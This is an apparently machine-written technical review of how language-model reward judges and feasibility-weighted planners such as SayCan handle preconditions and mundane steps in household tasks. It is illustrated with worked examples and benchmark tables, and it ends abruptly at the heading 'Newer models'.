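# Preconditions, subgoals and feasibility checks in language-model reward judges

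## Reward judges, preconditions and the steps that writing leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions (usually a neural network), to favour behaviour that earned more reward. A programmer can write down what counts as winning at chess, but nobody has a formula for a tidy kitchen or a courteous negotiation, so language models are now often used to judge such tasks. A reward judge is a language model that scores an agent's behaviour, where the scores are used as reward or to choose between behaviours. Its input is usually a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

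Language models get most of their information about the world from text, and people seldom write down steps that are necessary but very ordinary, such as opening a door, opening the oven to cook dinner, or eating to stay alive. A judge that learned from text might give these mundane steps too little credit, and an agent trained on its scores might then never learn them.

### From a score to a policy

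*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic scheme. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's aim (a phrase or a few examples), an account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the behaviour satisfies the aim. A small hand-written program turns the agent's behaviour into words. The language model, GPT-3 in their experiments, answers in words, and another small program turns the answer into 0 or 1. The agent then learns from that number as it would from any other reward.

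One experiment used a bargaining game in which the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money. The judge could label outcomes accurately from one example of the user's wishes if the example came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the judge's labels dropped by about 32% on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents by about 29%, so the agents largely learned the judge's mistakes. Two of the paper's three settings lasted a single move, so the experiments barely tested how the judge handles intermediate steps.

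This problem arises constantly for agents that operate computers or robots. A program can sometimes check the final state directly, for example by testing whether a file exists, but *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) calls such checks infeasible across a wide range of tasks and instead uses a judge that returns 1 or 0 for the whole trajectory. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a wrong 1 inflates the reported success rate and selects bad policies during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

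The mathematics is short. Write x for the task, y for what the agent does, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to y, and r for the judge's score. The simplest training rule changes the policy's parameters in the direction

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is an average over attempts and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change that would make y more likely. The score is therefore a weight on the update, as *REAL* (2026) explains: behaviour with a high score gets a strong push and behaviour with a low score a weak one.

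Many current systems use relative scores instead. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others in its group. If the judge gives every attempt the same score, the group provides no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks this failure as one of its measures of a judge. A single score per attempt also gives every action in the attempt the same credit, whether or not the action was useful.

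A process reward, which is a score for each step, is meant to fix that. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, add the judge's step scores to GRPO like this:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + λ × (score of the step − average step score in the group)

The advantage replaces r in the rule above, and λ is 0.5. The outcome advantage measures whether the attempt did better than its group. Scoring below the group's average lowers a step's advantage.

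### A drink from a closed fridge

Suppose a household robot is asked to bring Anna some juice, and the juice is in a closed fridge. The robot can't take the bottle unless the fridge door is open. The open door is therefore a precondition of taking the bottle, meaning a fact that must hold before the action can succeed. Opening the door is the prerequisite step that makes it true. "The door is open" can also serve as a subgoal, an intermediate state that a judge can check and reward.

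Suppose a judge scores each step by how strongly it is associated with the goal in text. For the goal of bringing juice, it scores reaching for the juice higher than opening the fridge door, which isn't associated with any particular goal. The robot makes two attempts. In one, it walks to the fridge, opens it and runs out of time. In the other, it walks to the fridge and reaches for the bottle while the door is still closed. Both attempts fail, so the outcome advantage is zero for each and only the judge's scores matter. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula.

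| Step | Score by association | Effect on the policy | Score against a list | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fridge (both attempts) | 0.4 | −0.025 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Open the fridge | 0.2 | −0.125 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Reach for the bottle, door closed | 0.8 | +0.175 | 0 | −0.375 |

Scoring by association teaches the robot to grab at a closed fridge door without opening it. In the two right-hand columns, the judge first lists what must hold (the robot is at the fridge, the door is open, the robot has the bottle), then gives 1 to a step that makes an unmet item true and 0 to any other step. This reverses the signs of the step advantages. If one of the attempts had succeeded, the outcome advantage would have outweighed these small step advantages, so scoring by association is most likely to do harm early in training and on long tasks, when no attempt in the group reaches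 the end.

The improvement depends on the list including "the door is open." The model that writes the list learned from the same text as the model that would have scored without one, so it may overlook the same precondition.

Opening the fridge is a blocking step, because the next action physically fails without it. Closing the fridge afterwards is a non-blocking step, a required step that the robot can skip without getting stuck, although it then misses the goal or meets it badly. Anna still gets her juice, but the milk is warm by morning. A reward for the outcome alone can eventually teach a robot not to skip blocking steps, since skipping one brings it to a halt. But a robot that leaves the fridge open can carry on, so the training signal penalizes the mistake only if the judge does.

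In one trajectory from Liu and colleagues, a real judge seems to behave very much like the association judge. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the judge's input ended with the action it was scoring. It gave 0.20 to opening the microwave and 0.79 to putting the still-cold mug in the cabinet.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar tendency over many decisions, though in a model that was choosing actions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list without writing any text, on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Jev favoured commands that mention an object or place from the task description. It chose correctly 99% of the time when such a command was correct, but only 36% of the time when such commands were wrong. When told to put a clean knife in the drawer,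 it carried a knife straight there without washing it, skipping a non-blocking step.

This pull may come from words shared with the task rather than from gaps in the training text, and the model may well have the missing fact. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked fast decision models factual questions about a situation as well as what to do next. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong choices came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. On ALFWorld, stating the next subgoal raised Jev's accuracy by 16 points, while no block of facts added more than 5. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to supply subgoals, but here too the model was choosing actions rather than judging them, and it had been given the right subgoal.

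### What text leaves out

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives the standard figures, counted in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times, "hugged" 610,040 and "blinked" 390,692. "Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Nobody has a true count of breaths, but the paper does include real counts for accidents. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often.

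They give two main causes. Speakers leave out what the listener can supply, a habit that the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation. Speakers also talk about what interests people. People hardly ever state some physical knowledge, because they have it before they can speak. One example, that you can't grab something out of reach, covers nearly all of the fridge problem.

The same paper also gives the best reason to doubt that the gap is fatal, which is that text can imply knowledge it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a complaint about a stuck fridge door implies that people open fridges to get at the food. A model that does more than count phrases could learn such facts from these implications.

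Colour has been the main test of how language models handle facts that writing leaves out. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with text and with language models. In Google's book corpus, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", because writers rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. The models of the time, which had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, matched the text more closely than the crowd workers' answers. Training on images as well reduced the problem but did not remove it.

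A year later Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the same objects. Picking each object's most common colour in the book corpus gives the right answer 36.3% of the time. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 64.9%, and it passed 80% on objects with one typical colour, where the bias should be strongest. As the PaLM models grew, their answers moved towards human judgement and away from the corpus counts, so very large models overcame some of the bias. But PaLM got those scores with five worked examples in the prompt. With none it managed 42.6%, which suggests that a model can contain an unstated fact and still need the right prompt to produce it. Liu and colleagues also warn against generalising from colour to visual reasoning as a whole.

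Kamath, Hessel and colleagues give a reason for that caution in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (February 2026). They studied models that take both images and text, focusing on four kinds of information that people leave out of captions: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after. They searched the training text for keywords, checked samples by hand, and estimated the percentage of entries that actually express each kind of information.

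| Training text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the LAION captions. They then tested 32 OpenCLIP models, which match images to captions and vary in size and amount of training data. Increasing scale did not improve results on spatial or temporal questions and helped very little with negation. It improved counting, but at that rate, reaching human level would take several orders of magnitude more computing. On spatial questions, the five model sizes scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

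Closed commercial models from 2024 did far better. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial questions and OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on temporal ones, although o1 scored only 64.7% on negation. Because their makers do not publish the training data, it is unclear from the scores whether scale or deliberately collected data made the difference. The OpenCLIP result does show that scale alone did not produce these skills in that family.

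Colour and temporal order may differ because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. A model can therefore assemble a rare colour pairing from common parts. Household steps could resemble either case. "Open" means roughly the same for a fridge and a cupboard, but the need to open them first is a fact about order.

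Their experiment with annotators is more relevant to lists. People captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the COCO instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 contained a temporal relation. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those figures rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind did not lead people to include the others, and asking for longer captions mostly produced more of what people already mentioned. If language models behave the same way, a general request to be thorough will lengthen a list without adding the fridge door.

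These studies tested facts and captions, not how a model scores the steps of a task, so extending their findings to reward judges is a contestable inference. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, and manuals and recipes do write steps out, though they rarely mention opening or closing doors. Judges may also be better at catching a missing step when its absence makes the next step impossible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that models almost always rate a possible event above an impossible one (a teacher buying a laptop against a laptop buying a teacher), but less consistently rate a likely event above an unlikely one. Taking a bottle out of a closed fridge is impossible, while leaving the fridge open afterwards is possible but undesirable, so this evidence suggests a judge would be more likely to miss the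 open fridge. However, the study tested only single sentences about single events.

### Why no list is complete

Even a writer with no reporting bias could not list every precondition of an action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem, and his paper *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. Someone can row across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and fit each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another, such as the absence of a leak or a sea monster. The same problem arises when a robot opens a fridge, since the door must be unlocked, the handle must hold, and the robot needs a free hand.

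McCarthy stopped trying to list every precondition. In his approach, a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner assumes that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the facts don't imply a leak, the reasoner assumes there isn't one. If someone then mentions a leak, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. This could not happen in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion.

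The qualification problem is a real limit for a reward judge, but a milder one than it sounds. A list of preconditions needs only those that do not already hold. Locked fridges and broken handles are rare, so the list can reasonably leave them out. But fridges are normally closed, so the list should include that the door must be open. Assuming that nothing stands in the way is safe for rare obstacles but wrong for doors, unless the facts given to the judge include that the door is closed.

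Researchers have tried four ways around this problem. The first is to ask the model to list preconditions or subgoals before it scores anything. The second is to weight the model's preference for a step by an estimate of whether the step can succeed from the present state, which also covers conditions nobody listed. The third is to let the agent try out the list, and add or remove items according to what fails. The fourth is to delay scoring until the attempt is over and give the judge the rest of the trajectory. When Liu and colleagues did this with the cold mug, the score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

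## SayCan: weighting a language model's choices by feasibility

SayCan is the best-known system that weights a language model's preferences by feasibility. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues built it for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen at Google and described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). It addresses a common failure in which a language model suggests something the robot can't do. For example, when someone says they have spilled a drink, the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even though the robot doesn't have one.

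SayCan selects actions rather than judging them. Nobody trained a policy on its scores, so its results are evidence about planning, and applying them to reward judges requires a separate argument.

### How SayCan chooses a step

The robot has a fixed list of skills. Each skill does one short task. It comes with a policy that moves the robot, a description such as "pick up the sponge", and an affordance function, which estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. Once a user has given an instruction, SayCan runs a loop:

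1. The language model assigns a probability to every description on the list, as the next line of a dialogue in which the robot answers the user with numbered steps. It writes no text of its own, so it can't propose a vacuum cleaner.
2. The affordance functions estimate how likely each skill is to succeed right now.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot executes the skill with the highest product.
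4. SayCan adds that skill's description to the dialogue and starts again, until "done" has the highest product.

Write i for the instruction, s for the state and ℓ for a skill's description. The product comes from this factorisation, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(progress on i | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(skill succeeds | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

SayCan's formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i). The first assumption is roughly right for a robot arm, although a failed grasp can also knock the can over, which is worse than no progress. The second is stronger, because it treats the likelihood of a phrase as a measure of the step's usefulness. If reporting bias makes a necessary step improbable as text, the formula treats that step as nearly useless.

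The success probability comes from a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts the total reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. Ahn and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the skill ends in success and 0 otherwise, and they do not discount later rewards. If the skill succeeds with probability p, the expected total reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so an accurate value function predicts the probability of success.

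The learned value functions for picking things up ranged from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded. The team attributes this narrow range to artefacts of training. They rescaled the raw values with (v − 0.2) / 0.3 and clipped the result to between 0 and 1, so a raw 0.35 becomes 0.5. There was also a mismatch in training, since the value functions came from reinforcement learning in simulation while the policies that moved the real arm had learned by imitating demonstrations.

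SayCan uses simple rules for the other skills. Going somewhere is scored by distance, and putting an object down always counts as feasible. "Done" gets a constant feasibility score of 0.1, so that the robot stops when nothing else is possible.

### A closed drawer and a raw steak

Two examples with invented numbers show what the product can and can't do. In the first, a user wants an apple that is in a closed drawer, and the robot is standing in front of it. In the second, a user wants grilled steak on a plate, and the robot is standing between the grill and the plate, holding the raw steak.

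| Task | Skill | Language probability | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Apple | Open the drawer | 0.05 | 0.90 | **0.045** |
| Apple | Go to the table | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Steak | Put the steak on the plate | 0.50 | 0.95 | **0.475** |
| Steak | Put the steak on the grill | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |

In the apple example, the language model strongly favours the wrong step, and weighting by feasibility corrects the choice without anyone having to write down that the drawer must be open. The same mechanism would cover a jammed gripper or an apple out of reach, provided the value function had learned about them. This is the method's main attraction, because no list of preconditions is ever complete.

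Feasibility lowers the scores of impossible steps but doesn't raise the score of the necessary one, which still needs a high enough language probability to beat the other feasible skills. If the language model gave "open the drawer" 0.01 instead of 0.05, the product would be 0.009 and the robot would grab at the closed drawer. SayCan would then add "pick up the apple" to the dialogue whether or not the grab had worked, and the language model would probably move on to delivering an apple that the robot doesn't have. If "open the drawer" isn't on the skill list, SayCan doesn't score it.

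Grilling the steak is a non-blocking step because raw meat can be put on a plate as easily as cooked meat. Grilling and plating are therefore equally feasible, and multiplying the language model's scores by feasibility doesn't change their ranking. Putting a mug in a cabinet without heating it first is a similar mistake, since the skipped step doesn't make the next one infeasible.

Catching such a mistake requires checking the history. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) includes such a check for a grilling task, in which the robot succeeds only if the meat ends up on the plate and the execution record shows that it was cooked beforehand. Somebody has to supply the cooking requirement. Similarly, the last stage of the household planner in *TaskGround* (2026) automatically inserts generic steps such as opening a closed container or freeing a hand, but leaves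 any requirement about how to do the task to an earlier stage.

### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills and used the ones that worked reliably enough to chain together. They gave the robot 101 real-world tasks involving 15 objects and 5 locations, with PaLM as the language model. Three human raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction and, separately, whether the robot had achieved it. Each judgment counted as a success if two of the three raters said yes.

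| System | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language model's top-scoring skill, no value function | 67% | not reported |
| Free text matched to the nearest skill, no value function | 74% | not reported |

According to the paper's introduction, accounting for feasibility "nearly doubles" performance over versions without it. The improvement in planning was more modest. Choosing the language model's top-scoring skill led to failure 33% of the time, and adding the value function reduced this to 16%.

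Much of the gain came from 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for its current situation, such as asking the robot to put a can on the counter when it was already holding the can. Planning success on these was 64% with the value function and 18% without it. On instructions that spelled out the steps, it was 93% either way. The gap on the 11 instructions makes sense because the prompt doesn't describe the scene and the language model has no other information about what the robot is holding.

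In the error analysis, 65% of the failures came from the language model and 35% from the affordance functions. On long tasks, SayCan failed mostly by stopping too early, such as after bringing only one of two requested items. Stopping is always physically possible, so weighting by feasibility does little to prevent this. SayCan also did poorly on requests with negation, such as one for a snack that isn't an apple.

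These tests contain hardly any evidence about doors and drawers. The robot opened drawers too unreliably for long tasks, so the team left that skill out of the main experiment. They added it in a separate test of 21 requests, such as restocking a drawer with cola. Planning succeeded on every request, but execution succeeded on only 33%.

The value function can't have produced the perfect planning score, so the result doesn't confirm the apple example. The team used a rule that made every drawer skill feasible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer, so putting a can into a closed drawer scored as highly as opening it. They also added three worked examples to the prompt, all of which include opening the drawer and two of which include closing it afterwards. The opening and closing steps most likely came from those examples. Worked examples also made a large difference in a text-only simulation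 of the kitchen tasks, where planning success was 88% with 17 examples and 10% with none, mainly because the model rarely output "done" without them.

### When the feasibility estimate is perfect

A third of SayCan's errors came from faulty affordance functions, so better ones should reduce its error rate. Later researchers, working in simulation, removed this source of error by giving SayCan the true feasibility of each action.

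*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) did this in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with 100 tasks in each of seven scenes. In the paper's own method, also called CAPE, the language model proposes a step. If the step fails, CAPE reports the failure to the model and asks for a corrective action. Some versions also name the violated precondition. Human annotators judged whether the plans were correct.

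| Planner | Plans executable | Plans correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without feasibility weighting | 72.52% | 38.15% |
| SayCan, perfect feasibility | 100% | 28.89% |
| SayCan, 6% of feasibility values wrong | 97.33% | 22.59% |
| CAPE, best version | 96.29% | 49.63% |

With perfect feasibility judgments, SayCan never attempted an impossible action, yet more than two thirds of its plans were wrong. A plan made up only of possible steps can still miss the goal. CAPE did better even though it let actions fail, apparently because explaining a failure to the language model helps it produce the missing step, whereas SayCan moves to the next-best option without an explanation.

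The comparison has weaknesses. VirtualHome has over 50,000 combinations of action and object, so Raman and colleagues had SayCan score at most 1,500 of them at each step. The planner without feasibility weighting wrote free text, so the weighting was not the only difference between it and SayCan. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022), in *LLM-Planner*, found a similar pattern on ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent follows household instructions using what it sees. They gave SayCan information about every object and possible action in the room. It completed 9.88% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms and 12.30% in familiar ones. Their planner, which writes out a whole plan and revises it when the agent gets stuck, completed 15.36% and 16.45% without that information. With revision switched off, it still completed 14.26% and 15.84%. SayCan also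 made more calls to the language model, 22 per task against 7 for their planner.

Both tests come from teams promoting a rival method. A third team, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), found SayCan slightly ahead of LLM-Planner in *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments*. They trained SayCan's affordance function in one set of VirtualHome scenes and tested it after moving objects, altering their physical state or changing the rooms. Averaged over their conditions, SayCan completed about 29% of tasks and LLM-Planner about 27%. But only 60–69% of the skills SayCan chose were executable, whereas an oracle guarantees 100%. There is no oracle outside a simulator, so 60–69% is the more realistic guide to new surroundings.

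### SayCanPay: adding an estimate of payoff

SayCan considers only the next step. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, add a third factor for how much a step contributes in the long run:

score of a step = Say × Can × Pay

Say is the language model's probability, Can is feasibility and Pay is the estimated payoff. Can and Pay are small networks that learn from several hundred expert plans in each environment. In Pay's training data, the last step of a successful plan scores 1, the step before it δ and the one before that δ², where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A step taken from an unrelated plan scores 0. If δ is 0.6, unlocking a door four steps before the last one scores 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, which is low but still higher than the score for an irrelevant action. Pay can therefore give a positive score to a mundane step that people seldom write about, as long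 as the experts took it.

Can measures more than feasibility. It is trained to pick the expert's next step from a set that includes another step from the same plan, which counts as wrong even if the agent could have performed it. Can therefore learns something about the order in which experts act, and might in principle detect a skipped non-blocking step, which a success probability cannot do. None of the experiments separates the effect of feasibility from that of step order.

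The clearest gain came in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent often has to unlock a door before it can fetch an object. When the language model Vicuna chose one step at a time, 62 of 100 plans succeeded using Say alone, 81 with Can added, and 88 with all three factors. In VirtualHome the figures were 32, 49 and 52. Can accounted for most of the improvement in success, and Pay also helped produce shorter plans.

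To test how much depends on the right step being among the candidates, Hazra and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle that always offered the correct step and two distractors. SayCanPay's success rose from 50 to 92 on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the main obstacle had evidently been the language model's failure to propose the right move. In VirtualHome it rose only from 52 to 64, so Can and Pay often failed even when the correct step was among the candidates.

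Learned feasibility scores can also make planning worse. On a task of putting blocks into bowls, the language model Flan-T5 succeeded 94 times out of 100 in unfamiliar set-ups, such as new colours or more blocks. Adding the Can network cut this to 26, and adding the Pay network as well cut it to 18. The two networks had learned from too narrow a set of plans, and their scores overrode the language model's choices, which were usually right.

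### Using feasibility as a reward

Hazra and colleagues remark that Can and Pay scores "resemble rewards", which suggests that such scores could be used for training as well as for choosing actions. Using SayCan's product as a reward would require the state before each action, a language model that gives probabilities for fixed phrases, and a success estimate for every kind of action the agent can take. The success estimates take the most work to obtain. *CWM* (2026), which trains a scorer to filter out infeasible actions, points out that SayCan needs reinforcement learning in the target environment to get them.

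A subtler difficulty is that SayCan compares options within a single state, whereas training compares scores from different states. In the apple example, opening the drawer won with a product of only 0.045. Suppose that the next two steps, picking up the apple and bringing it to the user, score 0.72 and 0.76. If every attempt in a GRPO group takes these three steps and succeeds, the outcome advantage is zero and the average step score is 0.508. Under the formula that Liu, Zhu and colleagues use for step scores, with λ at 0.5, the advantage of opening the drawer is

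0.5 × (0.045 − 0.508) = −0.23

Training would push the robot away from the step that SayCan had correctly chosen. Dividing each product by the highest product in the same state would fix this, because opening the drawer would then score 1, but putting the raw steak on the plate would also score 1.

Weighting a reward by the estimated chance of success gives less credit to the skills a robot performs badly, which are the ones training is meant to improve. The weighting makes sense when the robot is choosing which skill to use, but a judge that sees the finished trajectory could check whether the skill worked. The policy might also learn to repeat an easy, plausible step to collect its reward again. SayCan has a hand-written rule against repeating completed skills, and a reward would need something similar.

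Scoring whole plans this way would discourage non-blocking steps in particular. *Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) measures a plan's feasibility by multiplying the success probabilities of all its skills. Suppose each skill succeeds 95% of the time. A plan to open the drawer, take the apple and deliver it has a feasibility of 0.95³, or 0.86. Adding a fourth step, closing the drawer, lowers this to 0.81. The robot has to open the drawer to take the apple, but closing it only adds a chance of failure, so a robot trained to maximise feasibility would leave it open.

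Recent systems that do put feasibility into a reward mostly avoid these problems by checking it with rules. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, train a language model to write household plans, and a program executes each plan on a symbolic description of the scene. When an action violates a precondition, the program records the error and carries on. Leaving aside terms for format and length, the reward is

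R = (−0.5 + 2.5 × G) − V + 0.5 × D

where G is the fraction of goal conditions that the plan meets, V is 1 if any action violated a precondition and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the plan meets every goal condition.

In one example from Shi and colleagues, the task is to pack a gift basket. A plan that opens the basket, puts the candle in and meets every goal condition earns 2.5. A plan that skips the opening, which is a blocking step, earns 1.5 even if the program still counts every goal condition as met. Shi and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call a "conservatism trap", in which the planner gives up on parts of the goal to avoid violations. With these weights, an incomplete plan without violations must meet more than 80% of the goal conditions to outscore a complete plan with a violation.

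V doesn't count violations, so a plan that skips five such steps gets the same penalty as a plan that skips one. Closing the basket afterwards adds no reward unless the goal conditions include a closed basket. For tasks that start from a video, a model drafts those conditions and a language model checks them, so the usual omissions are still possible.

The trained 8-billion-parameter planner scored 97.3 on held-out household tasks, a relative improvement of 25.9% over its baseline. The score counts plans that met every goal condition without a violation. Training also used imitation of verified plans and rewarded brevity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the precondition penalty.

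Rule-based feasibility checks have also worked outside household tasks. *TripScore* (2025) trains language models to plan journeys, where a small edit can make an itinerary impossible. Its reinforcement learning uses only the rule-based part of the score, yet the plans also did better on the full evaluation and in experts' side-by-side comparisons. However, travel constraints are unusually easy to state as rules, and planning a trip doesn't involve handling physical objects.

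A language-model judge that scores preconditions during training would be closer to the original idea. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) publishes a set of judge prompts for reinforcement learning, including one on affordance preconditions. But the training run it reports targeted a different group of tasks, and the paper warns that a prompt's inclusion in the set doesn't mean the run used it.

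## Household tasks: which preconditions and steps models leave out

A judge that scores against a checklist gives credit only for what is on it, so it matters whether language models include ordinary steps when asked to list them. Researchers can test this directly in household simulators by asking a model for the steps of a chore, running the plan, and seeing where it fails. The models in these tests write plans or lists of preconditions and don't score anyone's behaviour, but a judge that writes its own checklist also has to identify a task's steps and preconditions.

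### Plans that people accept and a simulator rejects

In an early test, described in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 and other language models one chore with its steps, then named another chore, such as "Get Glass of Milk", and asked for its steps. The models got no description of the room.

Plans for 88 chores were scored on executability and correctness. Executability is the percentage of plans that the VirtualHome simulator can run. Each step must match one of the simulator's 42 actions, name an object the simulator recognises and have its preconditions met, so a plan that takes milk from a closed fridge fails. For correctness, ten people answered yes or no to whether each plan would complete the task.

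| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3, translated into permitted actions | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex, free text | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex, translated into permitted actions | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

The raters approved of GPT-3's plans more often than of plans written by people, but the simulator could run only about one in thirteen of GPT-3's plans. A plan can fail to run because it skips a precondition, such as opening the fridge, or because of its wording, so the low rate doesn't show how often GPT-3 left out steps. The three causes that Huang and colleagues list for untranslatable steps all concern wording, such as "open TV" where the simulator expects "switch on TV".

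Their remedy also addresses wording. After GPT-3 proposes a step, a second model finds the most similar of 47,522 permitted actions and adds it to the prompt, and GPT-3 continues from there. This made far more plans executable, but the raters judged fewer plans correct. The second model did poorly on compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked the necessary actions. The trade-off is therefore better evidence about the translation and the simulator than about which steps GPT-3 had left out.

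The correctness scores are even less reliable for detecting omissions, because people overlook ordinary steps too. Small models sometimes reduced "Go to sleep" to the single step "Go to bed", and some raters accepted it. Huang and colleagues suspect that these raters were also ignoring common-sense actions. They also cite an earlier check of 100 human-written VirtualHome plans, only 64% of which contained every necessary step.

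### Counting the missing steps

Two years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, separated the ways in which a plan can fail. They tested 18 models on VirtualHome and on BEHAVIOR, a second simulator whose chores take 14.6 steps on average against 8.8 in VirtualHome. Their software sorts failures to execute a plan into four main types:

- **Missing step:** an action's precondition doesn't hold, as when the agent fetches something from a box it hasn't opened.
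- **Wrong order:** the plan puts its steps in an order that doesn't work.
- **Additional step:** the plan repeats something already achieved, such as opening a box twice.
- **Affordance error:** the object doesn't allow the action at all.

Each cell below gives the percentage of plans with that error, first for VirtualHome and then for BEHAVIOR.

| Model | Missing step | Wrong order | Additional step | Affordance error |
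|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.1 / 36.0 | 0.3 / 9.0 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4 / 25.0 | 0.3 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.2 / 38.0 | 2.0 / 15.0 | 6.2 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 |
| o1-preview | 12.1 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 2.0 |

Missing steps were the most common of the four errors for every model in the table. Typically, the plan didn't have a seated agent stand up, or it had the agent take something out of a closed container without opening it first. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, left out a step in 6% of plans, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering may prevent many of these omissions, although the two models also differ in their training.

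A list of subgoals is closer to what a judge would use than a list of actions. Li and colleagues also asked the models for a sequence of intermediate states and had a search program find the actions in between. On VirtualHome, GPT-4o's rate of missing steps fell from 15.1% to 2.4%, though the search program can fill small gaps by itself and may account for part of the improvement. On BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (36% and 37%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 25% to 44% and o1-preview's from 6% to 25%. Asking a model for subgoals therefore doesn't guarantee that it will include the ordinary ones.

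Li and colleagues attribute some of the errors to reporting bias. For the task of serving a meal, every model generated a goal with the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. People do say "put the chicken on the table", and the simulator would allow it because a table can hold a chicken just as a plate can. This explanation is plausible for a few examples, but the team did not compare the errors with the training text.

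Recipes often leave actions for the reader to fill in. The 100 cooking scripts in *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for hidden failures in cooking plans, have between 2 and 18 written steps each, but carrying out a script takes 26.6 simulator actions on average. Part of the difference is only in the level of detail, since one written step can cover several actions.

### Newer models

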